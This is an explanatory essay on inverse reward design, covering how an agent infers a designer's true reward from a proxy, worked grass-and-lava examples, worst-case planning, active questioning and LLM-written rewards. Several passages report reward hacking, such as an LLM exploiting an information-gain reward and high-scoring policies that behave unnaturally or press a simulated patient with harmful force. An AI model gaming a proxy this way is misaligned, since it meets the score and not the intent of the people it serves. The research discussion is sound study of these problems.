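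"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on lawns and paths, but it later encounters lava. Her reward function returns a number for any input, including lava, but she never saw how the number for lava affects the robot. A reward with a heavy lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour in her tests, so her approval of that behaviour doesn't show which reward she meant.

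In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Hadfield-Menell described a more practical version. A company that makes tidying robots fills a warehouse with mock living rooms, and its engineers adjust the reward until the robot behaves well in them. The engineers then know that the reward works in the warehouse, but not whether it states what the company wants.

### The problem and its central assumption

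In the reward design problem, a designer who knows the true reward, at least implicitly, looks for a good proxy. In inverse reward design, the agent has the proxy and looks for the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the inverse problem by five things:

⟨R, M̃, R̃, π(· | r̃, M̃), r̃⟩

- R is the set of candidate true rewards.
- M̃ is the training environment, described without rewards.
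- R̃ is the set of proxies the designer could have written.
- π is the agent model, which gives the probability of each trajectory when the agent optimises a proxy in M̃.
- r̃ is the proxy she wrote.

The solution is a posterior over the possible true rewards R. The proxy rewards the designer can write may come from a different set. For example, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) lets the designer write simple linear proxies while the agent considers true rewards in which features interact.

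The method assumes that a designer is likely to choose a proxy to the extent that it leads to truly good behaviour in the training environment.

The assumption makes the training environment part of the evidence. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) instead assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment. Inverse reward design is compatible with this independence for the deployment environment, which the designer doesn't know when she writes the proxy. But if the proxy were also independent of the training environment, knowing what she had tested would not help the agent interpret the proxy.

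### From the assumption to a posterior

Suppose rewards are weighted sums of features, such as steps taken and cells of grass crossed, with weights w for the true reward and w̃ for the proxy. Let φ̄(w̃) be the average feature values when the agent optimises w̃ in the training environment. The average true reward of that behaviour is then w·φ̄(w̃), the sum of each average feature value multiplied by its true weight.

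A perfect designer would write the proxy that makes this number largest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a designer who tends towards good proxies but makes mistakes, and describe her with the Boltzmann model:

P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w·φ̄(w̃)) / Z(w)

Z(w) = Σ exp(β w·φ̄(v))

The sum runs over every proxy v that she could have written, and becomes an integral if the weights vary continuously. This is a reward-rational choice in which, as Jeon and colleagues describe it, the options are proxies and the grounding is the agent's behaviour in the training environment. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

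P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̄(w̃)) / Z(w)

The proxy's weights affect the posterior only through φ̄(w̃), so two proxies that produce the same training behaviour lead to the same posterior even if their weights differ.

### Grass and lava

Suppose a robot can reach its target in 4 steps, 2 of them on grass, or in 6 steps with none on grass. Each step gives a reward of −1. The true weight on grass is either −2 or 0, with equal prior probability. The designer can write either of two proxy rewards, one for each route, and she writes the one that sends the robot along the 6-step route. With β = 1, the likelihoods are as follows.

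| True weight on grass | Reward of short route | Reward of long route | Probability of the proxy she wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −8 | −6 | e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸) = 0.88 |
| 0 | −4 | −6 | e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴) = 0.12 |

The prior odds are even and the likelihoods happen to sum to one, so the posterior is also 0.88 for a weight of −2 and 0.12 for a weight of 0. The long route is worth −6 under both weights, so the numerators are equal. The likelihoods differ only because of Z(w), which depends on how much the designer could have gained by sending the robot over the grass.

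The result depends on which proxies she could have written. If three of them lead to the long route and one to the short, her choice is weaker evidence and the posterior for −2 falls to 0.77. If one leads to the long route and three to the short, it rises to 0.94. The result also depends on the agent model. The table assumes a robot that always takes the route with the higher proxy reward, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use one that is only more likely to take it. If the two proxies are grass weights of −2 and 0, their model lowers the posterior to 0.82.

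The proxy also gives little evidence about how bad grass is. If the candidates were −2 and −5, their posterior probabilities would be 0.47 and 0.53, because the long route is better under both.

The example can also include an unknown weight on lava, which is −10 or 0 with equal probability and independent of the weight on grass. Neither route in the training environment crosses lava, so this weight is multiplied by zero in every term of the numerator and of Z(w). Each value therefore keeps its probability of 0.5 in the posterior, even if the proxy explicitly gives lava a weight of zero. If the prior had linked the two weights, for instance because people who dislike grass tend to dislike lava, the evidence about grass would also have shifted the belief about lava.

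The same reasoning applies to features that always occur together in training, such as clean floors and heavy bleach use. The agent learns that the combination is good but not which part the designer cares about.

A feature can also be left undetermined because it never affects which option is chosen. Mindermann and colleagues give the example of a flight-booking agent whose owner dislikes stops and overnight flights. She adds a penalty for stops but forgets overnight flights, and she thinks the job is done because the agent picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted. The agent can learn from her proxy only that this flight is the best one available. It can't tell whether she would pay more to avoid flying overnight, and it later buys her an overnight flight that she would have rejected.

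### Computing the normalising constant

Z(w) is the difficult part of the calculation. The agent has to solve a planning problem to find φ̄(v) for a single proxy, and computing Z(w) requires solving one for every proxy the designer could have written. With 20 features and ten possible weights on each, that is 10²⁰ planning problems.

Bayes' rule has its own normalising constant, which is easy to confuse with Z(w). A conference reviewer suspected that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had confused the two in their paper, but withdrew the concern after they replied. The constant in Bayes' rule sums over candidate true rewards and, as Mindermann and colleagues explain, requires no further planning. They also reduce the computation needed for Z(w) by planning once for each proxy and reusing the resulting trajectories for every candidate true reward.

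Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two approximations. One samples a limited number of proxies, plans for each, and sums over the sample. They found that it helped to add the candidate w itself to the sum, as though the designer might have written the true reward. The formula in their paper, equation 3, reads

Ẑ(w) = w·φ_w + Σ exp(β w·φᵢ)

where φ_w holds the feature values obtained by optimising w, and φᵢ those obtained by optimising the i-th sampled proxy. The first term lacks the exponential and the β, which is almost certainly a misprint. In the grass example, with one sampled proxy for each route, the printed formula gives about −6 for a grass weight of −2, and a negative constant would make the likelihood negative. The term should be exp(β w·φ_w), which matches the definition of Z(w). A later paper with Hadfield-Menell among its authors, by Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018),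 *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, estimates the same constant with every term inside an exponential. With the correction, the example gives 0.88 again.

The grass example also suggests why the extra term helps. Suppose the sample contains two proxies and both send the robot the long way. The sum then includes no alternative to the designer's choice, so the posterior for −2 stays at 0.5. Adding each candidate's own best route restores the short route to the comparison for a weight of 0, and the posterior for −2 rises to 0.76.

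The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with one over trajectories:

Z(w) = (Σ exp(w·φ(ξ)))^β

In maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a demonstration with features φ̄ has probability exp(w·φ̄) / Σ exp(w·φ(ξ)). The likelihood in this approximation is the product of β such probabilities, where β is larger the more the agent trusts the designer. The agent works out how it would behave under the proxy in the training environment, then infers a reward as if it had seen β demonstrations with the average features of that behavior.

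The approximation matches the exact answer in the grass example, but it can differ when β is larger. At β = 3, the exact method gives grass weights of −2 and −5 a posterior probability of 0.50 each, while the imagined demonstrations give them 0.41 and 0.59. A demonstrator with a weight of −2 would cross the grass about one time in eight, so three demonstrations that avoid the grass are evidence for −5 over −2.

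Adding a constant to a feature on every trajectory changes neither the exact posterior nor the one from imagined demonstrations. Without this property, the inference would favour rewards that give every trajectory a high value.

### Demonstrations and the pragmatics of language

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour, whereas inverse reward design starts from a written reward and computes the behaviour, so the designer doesn't have to perform the task. The two methods are still close, since the second approximation reduces the proxy reward to a set of demonstrations in the training environment.

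They still differ in what they take the person's options to be. Suppose a third route has 5 steps and no grass, but none of the available proxies would make the robot take it. A person who demonstrated the 6-step route would give evidence that she objects to the shorter one. A designer whose proxy led to the 6-step route would give no such evidence, because she couldn't have chosen a proxy that led to the 5-step route.

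Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compare their method with pragmatics, the study of how context and alternatives affect how people interpret an expression. The cleaning robot made this kind of inference when it considered the other instructions its owner could have given. Bayesian models of this inference begin with an imaginary listener who takes words literally. A speaker chooses words to have the intended effect on that listener, and a pragmatic listener works back from the words to the speaker's meaning. In inverse reward design, the literal listener is an agent that optimises the proxy, the speaker is the designer, and the pragmatic listener is the agent that infers the true reward.

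In the reward version, the context is the environment the designer pictured the agent in. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell compared this to a job, where an employee who doesn't know what situations the boss had in mind will misread the boss's goals.

Daniel Filan, the interviewer, raised the concern that a program that guesses at meanings is harder to predict than one that does exactly what it is told. Hadfield-Menell replied that on complex tasks, a predictable program is often predictably bad. Filan also pointed out that a designer who knows the agent will interpret her proxy might write a different one, and the agent would then have to interpret that choice. The model includes only one round of this reasoning. Hadfield-Menell defended this limit by saying that the method is meant for designers who haven't thought of everything, and suggested that a designer who foresees a gap should add the missing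 case to the tests.

### Designers who make the same mistake repeatedly

The original experiments used artificial proxies, but Ratner and colleagues tried the inference on rewards written by people. Participants wrote a separate reward for each environment instead of tuning one reward to work in all of them. The algorithm treated each reward as evidence about the true reward and multiplied the likelihoods. Across a gridworld study and a robot arm study, writing separate rewards took participants 51.4% less time on average than writing a single reward, and the inferred reward had 69.8% less regret in new environments.

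These results are good evidence that the inference can combine human-written rewards, but the set-up favoured the central assumption that proxies lead to good training behaviour. In the gridworld study, the researchers showed the 30 participants the desired path and asked for a reward that produced it, so the proxies were likely to satisfy that assumption. The advantage was also largest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features.

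Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, gave people more freedom: 30 participants with training in reinforcement learning had an hour to write a reward that would keep the agent fed in a version of Singh and colleagues' hungry-and-thirsty gridworld. Of the final rewards, 83% led to the best behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% did when food and water were in opposite corners. Booth and colleagues take this as support for inverse reward design, since a reward that works in some layouts and fails in others is a poor definition of the task but may still be evidence about it.

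The study also found that 97% of participants added terms to guide the agent, such as a bonus for not being thirsty. An agent that took this bonus literally would treat quenching thirst as a goal. Inverse reward design handles such terms well because it relies only on the behaviour the reward produces, which in this case is drinking in order to eat.

The participants' mistakes are harder to accommodate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a designer's errors as independent slips that become rarer as they become more serious, and they list this as a limitation. In the study by Booth and colleagues, 83% of participants chose numbers by ranking how good each state was, often without considering how reward accumulates over time. One participant gave the highest reward to being neither hungry nor thirsty, and a smaller positive reward to being hungry but not thirsty. Under that reward, the best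 plan was to stay at the water and drink forever.

In the grass example, suppose the designer's true weight on grass is −2, but she habitually compares single cells without adding up the reward over a whole route, and so writes −0.5. The short route then scores −5 and the long one −6, so the robot crosses the grass. The posterior probability that she dislikes grass falls to 0.12. If she writes rewards for three similar lawns in the same way, an agent that treats the errors as independent counts the same mistake three times and lowers the probability to about 0.002.

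Testing should catch some of these errors. Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that the method assumes a designer who keeps revising the reward until the agent's behaviour suits the environment. However, in a study by Booth and colleagues, 53% of the final rewards failed to encode the task in every layout, even though each participant had to train at least three agents.

Good behaviour in tests can also depend on the learning algorithm. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues varied the discount factor, which sets how much an agent values later rewards relative to immediate ones. One reward function led to at least four times as much true reward at a discount factor of 0.8 as at 0.99. Inverse reward design can interpret a proxy correctly only if the agent model π describes the algorithm the designer watched, which may not be the one that later runs on the robot.

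The designer may be a program rather than a person. In *RDA* (2026), a program chooses a reward function to make the learned behaviour match an instruction. Inference from such a reward would need a model of how the program searches and scores behaviour, rather than a model of human error. The instruction would be more direct evidence of what the person wanted.

### Mistakes about what the designer tested or could have written

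An agent using inverse reward design needs to know which environment the designer had in mind. It can have a record of that environment if she developed the reward in a particular simulator or warehouse, but it has to guess if she just pictured where the robot would work.

A wrong guess about the designer's tests can be much worse than no information. Suppose the designer never considered lava, but the agent believes that her tests included a 4-step route with 2 steps on lava and a 6-step route with none. Her proxy gives lava zero weight, so in this imagined test the agent takes the lava route and she approves. If the true weight on lava were −10, that route would score −24 against −6 for the detour, and she would almost never have accepted such a proxy. The agent therefore concludes that lava is harmless, at odds of about 58 million to one.

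The opposite mistake does less harm here. If the designer did test the robot near lava and the agent doesn't know it, the agent keeps its prior belief about lava and misses what it could have learned. So when the record of the tests is incomplete, it is safer to leave out a doubtful feature than to assume the designer checked it.

The agent can also be wrong about which proxies the designer could have written. Suppose her software lets her change the penalty for each step but has no setting for grass. The robot would take the short way under every available proxy, so her choice is no evidence about grass and the posterior should stay at 0.5. An agent that thinks she could have penalised grass would become 88% sure that she doesn't mind it.

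Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) simulated errors of this kind in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. They list proxy rewards among the signals that can lead to these errors, though their tests used demonstrations. In the worst case, the simulated person had only poor paths to choose from and picked the least bad one. The robot assumed a different set of options, in which that path was the longest and crossed the most lava, so it inferred that the person preferred long paths through lava.

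In that class of error, regret averaged 2.06 and reached 24.7. It averaged only 0.23 when the best path was also unavailable to the person but the robot's assumed set included everything the person could have chosen. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a generous set of options. But a generous set can also mislead the agent, as in the grass example, where the agent went wrong by assuming the designer had an option she lacked.

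A different problem arises when the designer is mistaken about how the world works. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) describe an agent with two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and a designer who confuses the two. They prove that in such cases there may be no single reward that produces the expected result both in the world as the designer imagines it and in the real one, and conclude that this rules out inverse reward design.

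That conclusion is too strong. Their proof relies on rewards for taking actions, and since the agent can't act in either end state, the reward can depend only on which switch it presses. A reward for being in the safe state would lead the agent to the correct switch under either wiring. Inverse reward design can even recover such a reward from a badly written proxy. If the supervisor rewards pressing the left switch and the agent knows she believes it leads to safety, the agent can infer that she wants the safe state and press whichever switch actually leads there. This requires M̃ to include her beliefs about the switches. If the agent uses the actual wiring instead and she is mistaken about it, the agent will infer that she wanted the unsafe state.

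Mechergui and Sreedharan also report that a modified version of inverse reward design violated the user's expectations in almost all of their gridworld tests, with averages between 0.9 and 6 violations per setting. Instead of computing a posterior over rewards, they gave a high reward to every state that all optimal policies visited in the user's picture of the environment and a negative reward to every state that none visited. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this shortcut than against the original inference.

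### Terms written for untested cases

Suppose Alice knows that her robot may one day meet lava. She has none to test with, so she writes a penalty of −10 for lava. An agent that takes her reward literally will avoid lava. An agent that uses inverse reward design will calculate that the penalty made no difference in the training environment. It will therefore disregard the penalty, even though Alice wrote it for this situation, and leave its belief about lava at 0.5.

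This follows from the model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hold that rewards with similar training behaviour should be equally likely, whichever of them the designer wrote. Under this model, Alice is therefore equally likely to write −10, 0 or +10 for lava, whatever she thinks of it. That is reasonable in their original example, where the number for lava comes from a terrain classifier that has never seen any, but it makes little sense when someone chose the number deliberately.

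One remedy is to count lava as part of the environment she had in mind. If M̃ includes an imagined choice between a 4-step route with 2 steps on lava and a 6-step detour, the robot takes the detour under her penalty, and the posterior for −10 rises to 0.89. Hadfield-Menell gave similar advice on AXRP, suggesting that designers add missing cases to the development environment. He also pointed out that people choose test environments partly to convey what matters to them, and that the model leaves this information out.

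Another remedy is to model when people write a term. Suppose that 30% of designers who want the robot to avoid lava would write a penalty without being able to test it, and that 1% of those who don't mind lava would do so. If the agent starts at 50%, a written penalty raises the probability that Alice wants lava avoided to 97%. If she writes nothing, the probability falls only from 50% to 41%, because most designers who dislike lava would also have left the penalty out. The agent would then need a record of which numbers a person entered by hand and which were defaults or classifier outputs, and the reward function alone doesn't contain that information.

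## Acting on an uncertain reward: caution and questions

An agent that has inferred a posterior over true rewards still needs a rule for choosing a trajectory. The usual rule in reinforcement learning is to pick the one with the highest expected reward, but then the agent's uncertainty has no effect on its behaviour.

### Averaging over rewards

Suppose Alice's robot can reach its target in 2 steps by a shortcut that crosses one cell of lava, or in 5 steps by a safe path. Each step gives a reward of −1. Her training environment had no lava, so the posterior for the weight on lava is the same as the prior, with equal probability on −10, 0 and +10. The shortcut is then worth −12, −2 or 8, an average of −2, and the safe path is always worth −5, so the robot takes the shortcut.

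When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the expected reward of a trajectory ξ is

E[w·φ(ξ)] = E[w]·φ(ξ)

so, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, maximising it is the same as planning with the average weights. The average weight on lava is 0, and the robot drives over lava exactly as it would if Alice had told it that lava was harmless.

The posterior can still change the robot's choice by shifting the average. If the weight −10 had a probability of 0.6 and the other two weights had 0.2 each, the average would be −4, the shortcut would be worth −6, and the robot would go round. Those probabilities would have to come from the prior.

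### Planning for the worst case

The robot in "Inverse Reward Design" draws a sample of weights from the posterior and looks for the trajectory that does best under the least favourable of them:

choose ξ to maximise minᵢ wᵢ·φ(ξ)

The shortcut's worst value is −12 and the safe path's is −5, so this robot goes round.

The robot would also avoid the cell if it held gold. The robot has never seen gold either, so its posterior would be the same, and it would take the long way around and get −5 instead of 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list this as a limitation.

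The rule also does not account for how likely the worst case is. If a weight of −10 appears in the sample, it blocks the shortcut whether its probability is 1% or 99%. At 1%, it has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 10 and a 63% chance in a sample of 100, so the robot's caution depends partly on how many weights it draws.

The robot can take the worst case once for the whole trajectory or separately at each time step. Suppose it has never encountered lava or ice, and its sample contains two reward functions. One gives lava −10 and ice +10, and the other gives the reverse. A route that crosses one cell of each earns a total of 0 from them under both reward functions, so the worst case for the whole trajectory is 0. If the robot instead takes the worst case at each step, it counts −10 for the lava and −10 for the ice, a total of −20 that neither reward function would produce.

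Despite this, the step-by-step version was substantially more robust in preliminary tests by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They suspect the small sample explains the difference. The whole-trajectory version is cautious about every unfamiliar terrain only if a single sampled reward gives all of them bad weights, whereas the step-by-step version needs only one bad weight for each terrain somewhere in the sample. The step-by-step version is also easier to compute, because the lowest value of each state forms one fixed reward function that an ordinary planner can optimise.

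### Why caution needs a reference point

Adding a constant to a feature on every trajectory does not change the choice of a planner that maximises expected reward, but it can reverse the choice of a worst-case planner. For example, if the robot's software subtracts one from every route's lava count, the shortcut has a count of 0 and the safe path −1.

| Weight on lava | Shortcut, usual count | Safe path, usual count | Shortcut, shifted count | Safe path, shifted count |
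|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −12 | −5 | −2 | 5 |
| 0 | −2 | −5 | −2 | −5 |
| +10 | 8 | −5 | −2 | −15 |
| Average | −2 | −5 | −2 | −5 |
| Worst case | −12 | −5 | −2 | −15 |

For each weight, the difference in reward between the two routes is the same under both counts, but the worst-case planner switches to the shortcut because the shifted count makes the safe path look like the risky one. A feature's zero point is usually an arbitrary result of how the software was written, so the robot has to compare each trajectory with a fixed reference before it looks for the worst case.

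Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. If every candidate reward gives the starting state a value of zero, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. If the reference point is the average features from the training environment, the robot falls back on behaviour that resembles what the designer approved. The third reference point is the logarithm of each candidate's Boltzmann normalising constant, which favours trajectories that compare well with the alternatives under every candidate. The training features worked best, probably because the deployment maps resembled the training maps and nearly always contained a familiar route. A robot that moved from a garden to a warehouse might have no such route.

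A policy can also serve as the reference. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, plan for the worst case without a posterior. Their candidates are all the rewards that have a correlation of ρ with the proxy over the states and actions that a known reference policy visits. Every candidate gives the reference policy the same average reward, so the agent can measure any other policy against it. If the true reward is among the candidates, a new policy's gain in true reward is at least

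ρG − √(1 − ρ²) · √(D − G²)

where G is its gain in proxy reward and D measures how far its pattern of states and actions departs from that of the reference policy. Both gains are in standard deviations. With ρ = 0.4 and G = 1, the guaranteed gain is 0.11 when D is 1.1, but at D = 1.5 the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer rules out a loss. The further the agent strays to earn the same proxy reward, the less that reward is worth as evidence.

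The correlation doesn't limit the rewards of states the reference policy never visits, so the worst candidate reward function can make them arbitrarily low. Liu and colleagues worry that this makes the agent too cautious, and offer a version that considers only rewards that are weighted sums of known features. In tests that included traffic control, pandemic policy and glucose monitoring, their policies had better worst-case rewards than those from an earlier method that penalises departures from the reference policy. The version with known features did worse when the evaluation used features it had not been given. Someone also has to choose ρ, and there is no principled way to do that without knowing the true reward.

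### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design with worst-case planning in Lavaland, a gridworld version of Alice's problem. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the deployment maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The four conditions differed in what the robot could sense.

| Condition | What the proxy uses | What happens at a lava cell |
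|---|---|---|
| Side effects | One indicator each for grass, dirt, target and lava | The proxy applies a lava weight that training never tested |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors, each with indicators for grass, dirt and target | One sensor reads the cell as grass and the other as target |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell, whose distribution depends on the terrain | The proxy gives an arbitrary value to numbers unlike any from training |
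| Classifier features | The output of a classifier trained on grass, dirt and target | The classifier treats the cell as one of the three terrains it knows |

In the first two conditions, the experimenters picked the proxy at random. In the other two, the intended values were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. For the raw observations, they drew 1,000 examples of the three safe terrains and fitted a linear reward to those intended values. The robot in these two conditions had no feature for lava, so it could avoid lava only by recognising that its evidence didn't determine the value of a lava cell.

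The experiment measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava, with a robot that optimised the proxy literally as the baseline. It tested inverse reward design with both approximations of the normalising constant, one using sampled proxies and the other using imagined demonstrations. Inverse reward design reduced contact with lava in the side-effect and reward-hacking conditions, and the results with raw observations were essentially the same. In the reward-hacking condition, the cautious robot headed for targets that both sensors recognised, because it could not determine which sensor the designer had relied on.

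Classifier features were much harder for every method. The classifier labels each cell before the proxy scores it, so there is a fair chance that it mistakes at least one lava cell for a target, and a robot looking for targets will go there. Inference was also harder because it required finding linear rewards on the raw observations that explained behaviour planned on the classifier's output, a non-linear function of those observations, and working out which of those rewards the evidence did not rule out.

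The experiment shows that the posterior can represent useful uncertainty about a terrain that nobody named, but its design favours caution. The measure doesn't record whether the robot reached the target, so a robot that never moved would get a perfect score. Lavaland has no unfamiliar terrain worth visiting, so the experiment doesn't measure what a cautious robot would lose by avoiding such terrain. The researchers also chose their planner by comparing options on the first two conditions before running the full experiment. Because the only baseline followed the proxy literally, the results don't show how much of the benefit a simple detector of unfamiliar cells would have achieved.

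### What a question is worth

If the robot could ask Alice about lava, it could avoid both recklessness and excessive caution. Given a truthful answer, it would take the safe path and earn −5 if the weight was −10, and otherwise take the shortcut and earn −2 or 8. These rewards average 0.33, compared with −2 for always taking the shortcut, so a robot that maximises expected reward should be willing to give up as much as 2.33 in reward for her answer.

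A strict worst-case planner should give up no reward to ask a question, because its worst outcome after asking is still −5, the same as it can get by taking the safe path without asking. Caution alone therefore gives a robot no reason to learn what its designer wants, and the methods that ask questions choose them by a different standard.

Mindermann and colleagues use expected information gain. In their method, active inverse reward design, the agent offers the designer a small set of proxies and she picks the one that leads to the best behaviour in the training environment. The agent updates its posterior as in inverse reward design, then chooses the next set. The expected gain from a set is

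H(answer) − E[H(answer | true reward)]

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is how unsure the agent is about the answer, and the second is how unsure it would still be if it knew the true reward. Suppose there are two equally likely true rewards, and the designer would choose the first option with probability 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. The first term is 1 bit and the second 0.47, so the question is worth 0.53 bits. If the designer would be torn between the options under either reward, both terms are 1 bit and the question is worthless.

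In the flight-booking example, the owner's proxy revealed only that the $7 nonstop flight was the best one on offer. The agent can next offer her two proxies that both ignore stops, one of which selects an $8 daytime flight and the other a $6 overnight flight. She picks the first, and the agent learns that she dislikes overnight flights, which she had forgotten to penalise. Such questions can compare two behaviours that are both worse than the best, which a single choice from all the proxies cannot do. With five proxies and a designer who makes no mistakes, that single choice has 5 possible outcomes, but a series of pairwise choices can reveal any of 120 rankings.

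Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on simulated flight shopping, with 100 flights described by 20 features, and on a small navigation task. The agent learned more from the first answer when the set was large. But after as few as five questions, small sets led to lower regret in new environments than repeated use of ordinary inverse reward design, even when the agent chose the sets at random. Choosing them by information gain helped further. In another version, the designer adjusts the weights of one to three features while the agent fixes the rest. This worked even when the true reward depended on feature interactions that the proxies left out.

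These tests simulated the designer with the same Boltzmann model and β used for inference, so they provide little evidence of how well people would answer. The method's questions also can't cover lava if the training environment has none, because the designer would have nothing to compare.

### Changing the environment

The designer has to see the robot near lava to learn about lava. In Ratner and colleagues' method, the designer writes a separate reward for each environment. This makes it easier to use many environments, because adding one doesn't require revising earlier rewards.

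In Ratner and colleagues' robot arm study, 60 participants used sliders to set four weights, on the arm's distance from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table. In their gridworld study, the average rating for ease of use was 2.35 for designing one reward for all environments and 5.49 for designing a separate reward for each. Applying inverse reward design to the single rewards lowered their regret in the gridworlds, but separate rewards still did significantly better, so part of the benefit came from changing what people had to write.

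Follow-up studies over a wider range of gridworlds found smaller gains from separate design, with 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret. It had no clear advantage when each environment contained only two of the five features, which made the trade-offs trivial, or all five, which made each environment as hard as the whole problem. It saved significant time with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

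The robots in these studies planned with the average of the posterior, which would not have protected them from lava. This was still reasonable because the environments together covered the relevant features, leaving little uncertainty about the reward.

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the robot chooses the environments, whereas in the study above neither the robot nor the participants did. After each reward the designer writes, the robot looks for the environment in which another reward would tell it most about the true one. It tends to find environments where the current reward fails, although it doesn't search for failures directly. If the remaining candidates for the true reward agree about what to do in an environment, a new reward for that environment would teach the robot little.

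The test used a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and obstacles, with a reward built from six features. For simulated designers, the environments the robot chose led to lower regret than random environments or those with the most crowded traffic. One useful environment was a fairly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward caused a crash. Crowded scenes looked harder but often repeated problems that the designer had already solved.

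He and Dragan then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to write rewards over four rounds. There was no true reward to compare with, so they counted violations such as collisions and driving off the road. The robot's choices led to the fewest violations on average. Some of the failures it exposed, such as a car narrowly missing another, broke none of the rules, so a search for rule violations would have overlooked them.

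The method can choose only from environments that someone has already modelled. He and Dragan say it works best when the development environments include everything the robot will meet in deployment. A simulator with adjustable lava would let the robot discover that it should ask about lava, but someone would first have to think to include it.

### Directing questions at what people neglected

Information gain is a weak guide to which questions to ask when the robot is confidently wrong. If careless demonstrations have led it to conclude that passing close to people is fine, it will expect to learn little from asking about that. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses this problem for a robot arm that first learns from demonstrations and then asks people to compare pairs of trajectories.

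Before asking any questions, the robot sorts features into three groups. It keeps what it learned about features that the demonstrations handled consistently, and discards what it learned about relevant features that they handled poorly. It assumes weights near zero for features that a language model judges irrelevant to the task. The robot is then uncertain mainly about the poorly handled features, so choosing questions by information gain leads it to ask about those. It can also tell the person what it is unsure about and ask them to focus on that.

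In simulation, resetting the beliefs this way improved the reward of the chosen trajectories over standard active learning by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a kitchen scene where the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. In a study with 12 participants who answered ten questions per task, the new starting beliefs and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly, and combining them helped more.

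The study gave the robot the correct groups, so it didn't test what happens when the robot misjudges which features people neglected. In simulation, such mistakes discarded good evidence and worsened the robot's performance until new answers replaced it. With explanations, simulated performance also rose at first and then declined when only one feature needed attention, because people who focus on the distance to a person reveal nothing about how much it matters compared with keeping a cup upright. One participant was similarly unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's focus as the robot becomes more certain, but have not tested this.

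Language-model agents must also choose between asking and guessing. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) trains a model to ask clarifying questions by rewarding it for how much information the answer gives about the user's hidden goal, with zero reward if it doesn't ask. This reward is a proxy, and the model learned to exploit it. When an overly helpful simulated user revealed the goal in response to generic questions, the model earned reward without learning to ask good ones.

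### How people and programs write rewards in 2026

Few working reward designers use any of these methods. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* describes trial and error as still common among experts. The paper's own procedure narrows the possible weights by asking the designer about preferences. It treats the answers as evidence but assumes they are all correct, so a single mistaken answer can permanently rule out the true weights. A Boltzmann model would only make them less probable.

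In robotics research, language models now do much of the trial and error in designing rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which implements 14 published methods in one framework, describes the common procedure. A language model reads a task description and often the simulator's source code, then writes several reward functions as short programs. A learning algorithm trains a policy on each, the system scores the policies, and the model revises the more successful rewards. In one round of the Eureka method on a button-pressing task, the best of eight rewards led to 89% success and the worst to 0%. Researchers abbreviate both iterative and inverse reward design to IRD, but the iterative kind searches for a reward that scores well and does not infer what the designer meant.

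The score is often another proxy. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a study in which two of its researchers watched 67 learned policies on a set of simulated humanoid tasks. Nine policies earned at least three quarters of the benchmark's reference reward, and the two raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also scripted one policy that hopped while facing backwards and another that rocked in place, and both earned comparable rewards. In a caregiving task, a high-scoring policy for scratching an itch at one point pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The study was small and had only two raters, but even a few cases this odd show that the score left something out.

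Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, replace the benchmark score with a model that evaluates videos of the robot's behaviour. It splits the instruction into subtasks, assesses how well the robot completed each one and describes what went wrong. The new system's reward led a humanoid to push a package to its destination as instructed, whereas Eureka's had led it to throw the package. However, in the comparison of methods, human ratings of task completion agreed closely with benchmark scores on simple arm tasks but only weakly on the caregiving and humanoid tasks, where success can depend on forces and speeds that are hard to see in video.

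None of this treats the written reward as evidence in the way inverse reward design does. Lee and colleagues keep the reward with the highest score, and the final policy optimises it literally. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer, since it measures uncertainty in model-written reward code to find and refine ambiguous parts. But it does this during design, whereas a robot using inverse reward design stays unsure about lava after deployment. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) infer reward code from expert demonstrations, not from a written reward.

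The iterative methods already produce most of what the inference would need: a training environment, a set of candidate rewards, the behaviour each one causes, and a choice among them. When a person makes that choice, as in REvolve, they are answering a question much like those Mindermann and colleagues designed, and Bayes' rule could turn the answer into a posterior over reward functions. If the choice is based on a benchmark score instead, the same calculation would recover only what the benchmark rewards.

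## The assumption that people choose nearly rationally

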